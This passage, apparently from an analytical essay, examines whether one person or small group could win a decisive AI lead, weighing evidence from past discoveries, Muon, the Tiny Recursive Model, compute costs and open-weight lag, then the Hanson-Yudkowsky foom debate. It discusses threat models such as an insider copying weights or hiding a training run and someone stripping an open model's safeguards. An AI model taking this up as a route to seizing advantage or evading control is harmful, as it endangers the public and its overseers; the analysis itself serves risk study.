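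Merton would have objected that many of these single discoveries would have been multiple ones if rivals hadn't given up when they saw the result in print. Both may be true. The record suggests that more than one person could have made most discoveries, but someone could still easily be years ahead by luck.

### Teams, individuals and sudden jumps

Lone discoverers have become rarer since Newton's day. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) examined 19.9 million papers from five decades and 2.1 million patents, counting any work with at least two authors as a team's. Teams wrote 17.5 per cent of social science papers in 1955 and 51.5 per cent in 2000, and equipment costs explain little of that increase. Team papers also drew more citations than solo papers, and their advantage grew. By the end of the period, a team's paper in science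 and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo author's to reach 1,000 citations.

Citations measure how much other people use a piece of work, which is not quite the same as how far it departs from earlier work. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, tried to measure the departure directly in more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Their score for a paper is

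D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If the counts are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means that later researchers treat the paper as a fresh start, and a score near −1 means that they treat it as an addition to older work.

As teams grew from one member to fifty, the disruption scores of their papers fell by 70 percentile points, those of their patents by 30 and those of their software by 50. Solo authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because a paper with a short reference list gives later authors fewer older works to cite alongside it. It is still the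 best statistical evidence for the invention claim, because individuals start new directions more often than their share of scientific output would suggest. However, it doesn't show that they get far in those directions alone.

New directions don't usually bring sudden gains either. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked at 38 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to get as far. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a hundred. Only ten events produced a jump of at least a hundred years that also broke clearly with the past trend.

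*A prior for technological discontinuities* quotes AI Impacts' finding that 32 per cent of the trends contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. It also gives a looser count of 12 "big" jumps among 50 technologies. Both figures would mislead as a base rate for an ordinary technology. AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, which favours trends with jumps.

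*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) counts ten events as large and clear discontinuities, including the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a bridge. None was achieved by one person working alone. The closest case is a superconductor found in 1987 by two small university groups, led by Maw-Kuen Wu and Paul Chu, which carries current without resistance at temperatures that cheap liquid nitrogen can maintain. A few people can therefore make an enormous jump, but these groups had only a tiny lead. They were building on a discovery that two IBM researchers had made the year before, and a group in Beijing announced a similar material within weeks.

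### AlexNet and the Transformer

AlexNet is the usual example of a small team transforming AI. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built it as a neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units, and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs got five guesses at the main object in each photograph. All five guesses were wrong for 15.3 per cent of the photographs with AlexNet, compared with 26.2 per cent with the runner-up.

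The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011, so AlexNet made more than four years of progress at the old pace in one year. AI Impacts included it among its case studies and found that it fell short of a ten-year jump. AlexNet's lead over other groups was shorter than four years. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had won smaller image contests in 2011 with the same type of network, also trained on graphics chips. Within a year of the AlexNet paper's publication, a rival entry got the error rate below 12 per cent.

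The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from eight people working at Google in 2017, and their paper lists them as equal contributors. Earlier language models mostly read text one word at a time. A Transformer uses a technique called attention to compare all the words in a passage at once, which lets developers spread training over many chips. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that switching to the Transformer was worth almost two years of the field's progress, with a wide margin of error. Attention dated from 2014, and a month before the Transformer appeared, a Facebook team working on the same bottleneck published a different translation model that also avoided reading word by word.

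Most of the improvements that followed also came from companies. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traced each technique in the ten largest publicly documented language models to the organisation that first published it. Developers had adopted Google's techniques most often, and OpenAI's about a third as often.

An advance credited to a company can still be one person's work. Cottier and colleagues cite two papers that Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's eight authors, wrote alone at Google. The first, from 2019, presents a way to reduce the data a model must fetch from memory for each word it writes. The second, from 2020, presents a change to a formula inside each layer. Shazeer had no explanation for why the new formula worked and credited "divine benevolence". Both ideas spread widely, but the gains were useful rather than large, and the second idea came from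 trying out variants, which any well-equipped laboratory could have done.

### Muon

Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in October 2024, is the best recent case for the lone inventor. It is an optimizer, the procedure that sets how a model's weights change after each batch of training examples. The usual optimizer, AdamW, computes a separate step for each weight, while Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and adjusts the whole step together.

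Any proposed change to the matrix can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and S holds the size of the change in each. In practice, a few directions dominate. Muon drops S and uses approximately UVᵀ instead, so every direction gets about the same weight. Jordan suspected that this helps because some of the neglected directions matter for learning. Computing U, S and V exactly would be far too slow, but five rounds of matrix multiplication approximate UVᵀ closely enough.

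Jordan tested Muon in a public race to train a small language model to a fixed standard, where it improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. Seven researchers set the next twelve records, all with Muon. This is stronger evidence for Muon than an ordinary comparison, because any of them could have won by showing that a well-tuned AdamW was just as good.

Jordan had help from the write-up's six other authors, including Yuchen Jin, who supplied most of the computing time, and Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, whose paper recommended the fast approximation. Bernstein had also been posting theory about a very similar method for several months. Other researchers had published optimizers based on the same idea in 2015 and 2022, though without the same speed or results. If Jordan had done nothing, Bernstein or somebody else would probably have developed the method within a year or so.

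Others then made Muon work in large models. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues added a term that keeps weights from growing too large and adjusted the size of the steps, then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to NVIDIA, the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-5 also used Muon. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it made training faster and more stable.

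Researchers disagree about how much Muon improves efficiency. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found it about twice as efficient as Adam, a close relative of AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers with equal care and found much smaller gains. The best ones, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They also found that many published comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW, and that correcting a single setting doubled its speed.

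The answer also depends on what one measures. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired tests that gave both the same amount of data. When the two were compared by training time, AdamW did better on language models, because the standard version of Muon spent more than half of that time on its own calculations. The models were small, and this overhead should be much lower in large ones.

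At 4.5 months per doubling, a twofold gain equals 4.5 months of the field's progress, and a gain of 1.1 times equals less than three weeks. DeepSeek's adoption of Muon suggests that it is useful at the largest scales, but not that the gain there is close to twofold. In Wen and colleagues' tests, two rival optimizers, Soap and Kron, did about as well as Muon and beat it when models were trained on a lot of data for their size, so the field could have had most of the benefit without Jordan.

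### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) is the clearest case of work by one person. Jolicoeur-Martineau, working at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montréal, was the sole author of the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and solves puzzles by repeatedly revising a draft answer. In each cycle, the model updates a stored set of intermediate numbers six times, then uses them to revise the draft.

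The Tiny Recursive Model scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which a solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8 per cent, though a larger language model, Grok 4, had already scored 66.7 per cent. The result is weak evidence of the kind of leap a rogue programmer might make, because the Tiny Recursive Model handles only the type of puzzle it trained on, whereas R1 is a general language model. The version that solved 87.4 per cent of very hard Sudokus solved no mazes, and a different version solved 85.3 per cent of the mazes.

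Jolicoeur-Martineau was also simplifying the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which nine researchers had published in June 2025. It had two networks and a justification drawn from neuroscience. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, then found that most of the model's benefit came from the repeated correction. Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the neuroscience and one of the networks. The most valuable change was to train the model on a full cycle of updates. The earlier team had trained on only the last steps. Without this change, accuracy on the Sudokus was 56.5 per cent.

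On ARC-AGI-1, the improvement over the nine-author model was about four percentage points. It came roughly four months later, after the foundation had already pointed to the part that mattered. Many others have since worked on the same problem, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes at least half a dozen related designs, one of which also removes the separate draft answer. A lead of more than several months seems implausible.

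### Large models and secret methods

Jordan and Jolicoeur-Martineau published their work, so neither held a lead for long. OpenAI's o1 is a better guide to how long secrecy can preserve a lead. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 but kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores in mathematics and programming, in January 2025. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before the preview, so its true lead was longer than four months. But DeepSeek learned from the preview that the approach worked, which is often the most useful thing to know. *DeepSeek-V4* puts DeepSeek's later model of that name about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

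OpenAI lists hundreds of contributors to o1. DeepSeek credits about 270 people in research and engineering for its V4 models, and another 48 in business and compliance. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's account of that family of models, lists more than 3,000 names. Smaller teams can build respectable models below the frontier. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits 43 people for a South Korean model, 20 of them for work on data and 18 for the model itself.

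These lists overstate how many people an advance needs, because they include everyone who prepared data, kept the computers running or tested the result. They also don't show who had the ideas. DeepSeek names three main upgrades in V4, and only one, a form of attention that needs less compute for long texts, was largely its own. The second, Muon, came from Jordan. The third adapts hyper-connections, another group's method of passing information between layers. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many layers of them, and a team of 20 published a fix. So the ideas in frontier models can come from very few people, but getting them to work together takes many more.

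The table compares the cases on the three questions. The lead times for the published AI advances are rough judgements, because nobody can observe when someone else would have made the same discovery.

| Case | Gain | People | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus, 1665–66 | A new branch of mathematics | 1 | About 9 years |
| Fission bomb, 1945 | A new class of weapon | About 130,000 | 4 years, shortened by spying |
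| Fusion bomb, 1952 | Explosions hundreds of times larger | 2 for the idea, thousands to build it | 3 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Over 4 years of progress on one contest | 3 | About a year |
| Transformer, 2017 | Almost 2 years of progress in language models | 8 | Perhaps 1 to 2 years |
| Shazeer's layer formula, 2020 | Small | 1 | Unknown, probably short |
| Muon, 2024 | 1.1 to 2 times the training efficiency | 1, with 6 others | Up to about a year |
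| o1, 2024 | Much better reasoning | Hundreds | More than 4 months |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | Large on a few puzzles, none elsewhere | 1 | Several months at most |

### What pay offers show

Companies pay very large sums for individual AI researchers, which would be odd if individuals mattered little. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about 250 million dollars over four years. A year earlier, according to the Wall Street Journal, Google had paid 2.7 billion dollars in a deal with the start-up Character.AI, largely to get Shazeer back.

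Companies that make such offers evidently think researchers differ enormously in value, but the offers are poor evidence that any one researcher could make a decisive advance. Deitke's offer comes to 62.5 million dollars a year, and Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about 70 billion. A researcher could earn the money back by making that spending 0.1 per cent more productive, which would take an improvement far smaller than Muon.

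A company may also be buying experience with very large training runs, knowledge of a competitor's methods, or a famous name that attracts other recruits. Most of the value depends on the employer, since a 0.1 per cent improvement is worth 70 million dollars only to someone with 70 billion to spend. The offers are therefore better evidence of what a person can do inside a large company than of what they could do alone.

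### Whether any AI case meets all three conditions

None of the AI cases combines a large gain, a single author and a long lead time. The solo advances were small or narrow, while the large ones took at least three people and gave them a lead of perhaps a year or two at most. This should lower confidence in the invention claim, though six cases can't rule it out. If one major advance in ten were of the kind Carlson fears, a random sample of six would miss it about half the time. The sample is also biased, because an inventor who kept a discovery secret would not appear in it.

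Leads of a few months are common in AI, and one might eventually be decisive, because a lead becomes more valuable as take-off approaches. But whoever held it would have to keep improving AI about as fast as the whole field does, and no lone inventor in the table had the means to do that.

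## Whether a discovery can be made and used with little compute

A lone inventor needs compute to run the experiments that show an idea works, and then to train a model good enough for the idea to matter. One person could now repeat the experiments behind several major advances for a few hundred dollars or less, but training a leading model from scratch costs tens of millions.

### What compute costs at the end of 2026

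In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model with 1.5 billion parameters, for about $43,000. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that by January 2026 he could train a model in three hours, for $73, that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests. Karpathy used eight H100s, Nvidia's AI chips, which together cost about $24 an hour. Apidog, a software company, reports a later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly price.

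A somewhat larger budget buys a considerably better model. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes an evening project that trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 65 billion tokens. The run took 43 hours on eight rented B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, and the model scored 0.384 on the tests where GPT-2 had scored 0.257. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1.5 × 10^18 per dollar.

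Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives 10^26 FLOP as the current size of the largest training runs, which is about 66 million dollars at Vergnes's price. Older chips cost more for the same work. According to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours in 2024, or about 93 million dollars at Karpathy's price. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on a related chip, or about 8 million dollars. Someone with eight chips would need 440 years to train the Llama model and 40 years to train DeepSeek-V3. These figures cover only the final training run, not staff, data or earlier experiments.

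### Finding an improvement

Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the first systematic estimate of how much compute discoveries take in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett listed 36 innovations that developers used to pretrain Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a language model learns to predict text.

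For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. Barnett also recorded how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform, because some ideas need many chips at once but only for a short time. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. The researchers trained each model on eight chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's.

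A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett was testing whether governments could slow progress by capping compute, but the same limits reasonably describe what an individual can afford. GPT-2's training compute costs about 1,300 dollars at Vergnes's price, and Karpathy rented eight H100s for 24 dollars an hour.

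Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no total compute, because they are faster ways to do the same calculation and a researcher only has to check that the answer is unchanged. Several of these nine still needed a large cluster. One method of dividing a model among chips was tested on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s. Only about a third of the 36 innovations clearly fit within the limits on both total compute and hardware speed.

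The innovations within reach of an individual are also mostly the older ones. All eight from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2, and seven took over 30 times as much. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, Barnett found that the amount grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the compute a dollar could buy grew by a factor of only 1.3. The cost of finding such an innovation therefore roughly doubles every year.

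| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Cost at Vergnes's price |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments in the Transformer paper, 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 26 dollars |
| Experiments on Shazeer's layer formula, 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 370 dollars |
| Repeating GPT-2's training exactly | 2 × 10^21 | 1,300 dollars |
| DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention, 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 100,000 dollars |
| Training models to predict several tokens at once, 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 250,000 dollars |
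| Median innovation in 2028, if Barnett's trend continues | 10^24 | 660,000 dollars |
| A frontier training run | 10^26 | 66 million dollars |

Small experiments seldom use chips as efficiently as Vergnes's run did, so the real cost of the cheaper items might be several times higher. Barnett's totals also leave out unpublished failed experiments and later work to confirm that an idea holds up in large models, so they understate the compute that discovery required.

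On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to use it sparingly, so they may have used much more than they needed. Jordan found Muon while trying to train a small model as fast as possible, in the same year that DeepSeek and Meta were using 10^23 FLOP on single ideas. Barnett's list also excludes improvements made after pretraining, which may take less compute to find. A person with a few thousand dollars can probably still find some useful improvements, though a smaller share of them than ten years ago. Laws that apply only above a high compute threshold would not cover this work.

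### Profiting from an improvement

A discovery made on a small machine may not help much there. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied how the benefit of past improvements depended on compute. They measured this benefit as compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance. If the old method needs C FLOP, the new one needs C/f(C), where f(C) is the gain. An improvement is scale-dependent if f(C) grows with C.

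In their first set of experiments, called ablations, they took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed. Multiplying the separate gains together, including the gain from the Transformer itself, predicted that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as its predecessor, but the measured figure was 7.9. Components work best alongside others from the same design, so replacing them one at a time exaggerates what each contributes.

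The Transformer's predecessor was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). In the second set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and compared how quickly their errors fell as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly low standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach the highest standard they compared. Extending the two curves to the amount of compute developers used in 2017 gave about a 77-fold gain.

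The gain grows because the two error curves have different slopes. Suppose that, above some minimum that no model can get below, error falls in proportion to C^(−α) with the old method and C^(−β) with the new one. The gain is then proportional to

C^(1 − α/β)

If α = β, the gain is the same at every scale. If α is 0.07 and β is 0.10, the exponent is 0.3 and the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A method that saved a factor of 80 on a large training run would save only a factor of 10 on a run a thousandth of the size. (These slopes are only for illustration.)

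Gundlach and colleagues found one other scale-dependent improvement, a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Until 2022, many developers followed a rule that made large models too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Correcting the rule made almost no difference at small scale, but at 2023 levels of compute it made training an estimated 3.7 times as efficient. By extrapolation, all the improvements they studied together made training 3,360 times as efficient at that scale, which is 11.7 doublings. The Transformer and the corrected rule account for 10.4 of them. With only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain in efficiency might be as little as 20 times, which is less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

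The figures for large models are the least certain. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and even the result for 2017 is an extrapolation, so a small error in either slope would produce a large error by 2023. Forethought quotes an earlier version of the paper that put the 2017 gain at 91 instead of 77. Developers have also spent years learning how to tune Transformers, and similar effort might have narrowed the LSTM's disadvantage. But the increase from 7.9 to 29 was measured rather than extrapolated, over a range of compute that is tiny by current standards.

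Forethought argues that scale-dependence may matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. They counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token, as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites one study that estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Although these estimates differ, both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

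#### Why scale also affects discovery

A scale-dependent improvement can be hard to recognise in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even make small models worse. The Transformer was easy to recognise as an improvement because it was already far better than the LSTM at a scale that now costs 26 dollars. The rule for dividing compute between model size and data was much harder to get right. Barnett estimates that the experiments that corrected it took 10^23 FLOP, which costs about 70,000 dollars at Vergnes's price.

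Forethought points out that as developers use more compute, the benefit of a scale-dependent improvement grows so large that even a poor version of it stands out. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, a badly built one would still beat the LSTM by a huge margin at current scales. So an outsider who found the next such improvement early might have trouble proving that it worked. As compute grew, the laboratories best able to use the improvement would be increasingly likely to find it themselves, which would shorten the outsider's lead.

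#### How much is left to find

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, Byrnes (2026) interprets the same history differently, sorting improvements in language models into five groups: better learning algorithms, methods for handling longer texts, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and changes that are hard to express as efficiency, such as training a model to reason. Byrnes thinks that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the corrected rule for model size, have probably improved training efficiency by a factor of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.

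Byrnes checks this account against Karpathy's result, which was 600 times cheaper than the original GPT-2. A plausible breakdown is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from better data. These are rough guesses, chosen to see whether the account could fit the total. If they are about right, a new algorithm is only one of several things a developer needs, and some of the others depend more on money and staff. For example, companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts.

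Byrnes has never trained a language model and relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so his post is not independent support for their results. One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six of the field's more than 40 innovations, and that Muon alone gave about a twofold gain. A coauthor of the paper replied that they had set out to explain progress only up to 2023. Wen and colleagues also give a much lower figure for Muon than the commenter did.

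MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a very different estimate, that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, counting improvements made after pretraining. The result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, that used an unusual amount of compute for their performance. If the trend continued for two years, training a model equal to today's best would cost between $20,000 and $260,000, instead of $66 million.

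That would put today's capabilities within reach of many individuals, which matters a great deal for misuse. It would not give any of them a lead, because the best models would have improved by then. The estimate also includes gains from training small models on the output of larger ones, which someone must build first.

### Starting from an open-weight model

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the results of a multi-million-dollar training run for free. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. On 3 December 2026, the top open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index of AI progress, a level that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored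 368. Amazon Ergo, the top American open-weight model, trailed the closed models by 177 days.

Other measures mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months for the length of task that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a larger gap in hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private results may be more accurate, because developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not. All these figures exclude laboratories' unreleased models, which are further ahead.

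Modifying an open-weight model can take very little compute. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, it trains two thin grids, 5,000 by 32 and 32 by 5,000, and adds their product to the original, so it adjusts 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that gave very strong results as a coding agent with an addition of this kind. Even retraining all the weights of such a model on 100 million tokens would take only about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost 11 dollars at Vergnes's price.

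The best open-weight models are harder to run because they are so large. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up nearly twice the memory of a machine with eight B200s. Two or three such machines would cost between 1,100 and 1,700 dollars a day. A determined individual could afford that for weeks or months, but probably could not afford to run the thousands of copies that an automated research workforce would require.

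An open-weight model also removes part of the obstacle that Gundlach and colleagues identified. The Transformer's advantage at large scale is already built into the weights, so anyone who downloads them can try ideas on a large model without training one. This could be especially useful for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, the method behind recent reasoning models. Forethought thinks this method probably works poorly below a certain scale, although nobody has measured the effect well.

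But downloading a model helps only with improvements that apply to a finished model. A better way to train it on new tasks, or better scaffolding, can be added immediately. A new optimizer or a fundamentally different design usually requires pretraining from scratch, which takes the full amount of compute.

#### How large the improvement would have to be

Someone who starts from an open-weight model must catch up with the leading models before gaining any lead. Chan and colleagues put the time for software progress to double training efficiency at 4.5 months. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, or doubled about every 5.9 months. If both trends continue, their combined effect doubles about every 2.6 months.

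At that pace, a person who starts three months behind needs an improvement equivalent to about 2.3 times the compute to catch up. Someone four months behind needs 3 times, and someone ten months behind needs about 15 times. Fifteen times is more than the gain from reasoning models, which one estimate puts at 10 times the pretraining compute. These figures are rough because a gain in training efficiency doesn't translate exactly into test scores, but the chance of success seems very different if the gap is Raschka's three months rather than the ten months on private tests.

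Catching up with the whole field would also not be enough for a decisive lead, because the person would then have to keep up with its pace. An improvement that made AI much better at AI research might let them do this, but laboratories that learned of it could apply it to many more copies of a stronger model.

### Who lack of compute would stop

The outside inventor probably has enough compute to discover an improvement to pretraining, but not to use it. This limit might not apply to a large improvement to models that have already been trained, or to a new kind of AI that needs far less compute, which Byrnes expects to arrive eventually. The history of language models is weak evidence about how likely such an AI is, because the experiments all compare methods that need a lot of compute to work well.

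An inventor who doesn't want to keep the lead could simply publish the idea, which would take no compute beyond the original experiments. A laboratory with enough compute could then put the idea to use within weeks. This would still be a rogue programmer problem if developers had agreed to keep such ideas secret. The inventor would have no control over how others used the idea, but a mistaken person might not want any, and an amoral one might be satisfied with the credit.

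Training costs do even less to stop the assembler, who starts with a model that somebody else paid to train. The main limits on the assembler are that open-weight models lag behind closed ones and that very large models are expensive to run. These limits make an assembler unlikely to overtake the leading laboratories, but they would not prevent someone from removing a model's safeguards or releasing a dangerous version. If a model capable of starting a take-off ever became open-weight, the cost of training it would no longer prevent an individual from using it to do so.

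The insider does not have to buy compute, because the laboratory already has it. A small experiment could pass as ordinary work, but a frontier training run would be difficult to hide because it would occupy thousands of chips for months. An insider who copied the weights of a finished model would not need a secret training run, and would also avoid the lag that holds back the assembler.

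## The case for a new kind of AI that a few people could build

One person can afford to discover some improvements to language models but cannot afford to train a leading one. A different kind of AI that needed thousands of times less compute would remove that obstacle. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to make future AI safe, expects such an AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), whose title uses a slang term for a sudden take-off, he argues that a small group could take it from obscurity to superintelligence within two years. Many objections to his argument go back to an older dispute about whether one small project could outgrow the rest of the world.

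### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He thought that no more than three bursts of mutually improving tools in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

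Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before almost anyone else took them seriously. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, and doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

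Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the work. Engelbart's team still did most of its thinking with ordinary brains, which the tools did not improve, but an AI that rewrites its own code improves the system that does the inventing. Yudkowsky's main precedent was human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that took over the planet.

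Hanson listed conditions that help one competitor pull far ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. A lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, which Hanson called "lumpy design", and when early success brings resources for later success. It tends to be small when information leaks or competitors need one another's products. Hanson thought information leaks much more easily now than it did in prehistory. According to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the AI revolution to be as gradual as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution.

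Language models have fitted Hanson's account better so far. Large companies built them from enormous amounts of data and many small improvements, and rivals copied the important advances within about two years, sometimes within months. But this is weak evidence about a different kind of AI, whose design might depend much more on a few large advances.

### Christiano's objection to sudden jumps

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case against sudden jumps. He argued that before anyone builds an extraordinarily capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which people will already be using to make money and do research. He expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If he is right, a rogue programmer with a new AI would face companies and governments whose own AI was nearly as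 good.

Yudkowsky pointed to technologies with thresholds, such as the nuclear chain reaction, and again to the human brain. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting apes for the ability to invent technology, so a sudden rise in that ability was unsurprising. In industry, by contrast, many people are trying to build valuable technology directly. His argument seems right as a general rule, and AI Impacts' survey of past technologies also found few large jumps.

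Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with huge profit potential. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat are poor comparisons, because nobody was spending billions to invent them. Byrnes also compares the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found by June 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. A mathematician at Anthropic has since proved it with the company's AI, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

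In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano found a prediction on which their views differed. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, favouring it by about two to one. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sees equally weak evidence for Christiano's view, because massive investment in AI came before any sudden jump, as that view predicts.

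### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes starts from the human brain, the one general intelligence known to work. Its folded outer layer, the cortex, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards the cortex as a single learning method that begins with almost no knowledge and can learn nearly anything. Even if that is wrong, the design of the whole brain has to fit in the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of information, most of it unrelated to the brain. Yet people with this one basic design invented farming, science and rockets.

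It follows that a compact and very powerful learning method exists. Byrnes believes that language models lack it and that developers make up for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering. A person can learn to operate a new remote-controlled robot with only a few hours of practice. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to learn jobs the same way, without humans or AIs first having to run a research project for each one.

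The existence proof does not show how hard the method is to find. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the cortical layers, and none has produced a practically useful simulation. A commenter quotes the AI researcher and neuroscientist Beren Millidge as saying that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If Millidge is right, the brain is much weaker evidence that something better remains to be discovered.

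### Whether one graphics card is enough

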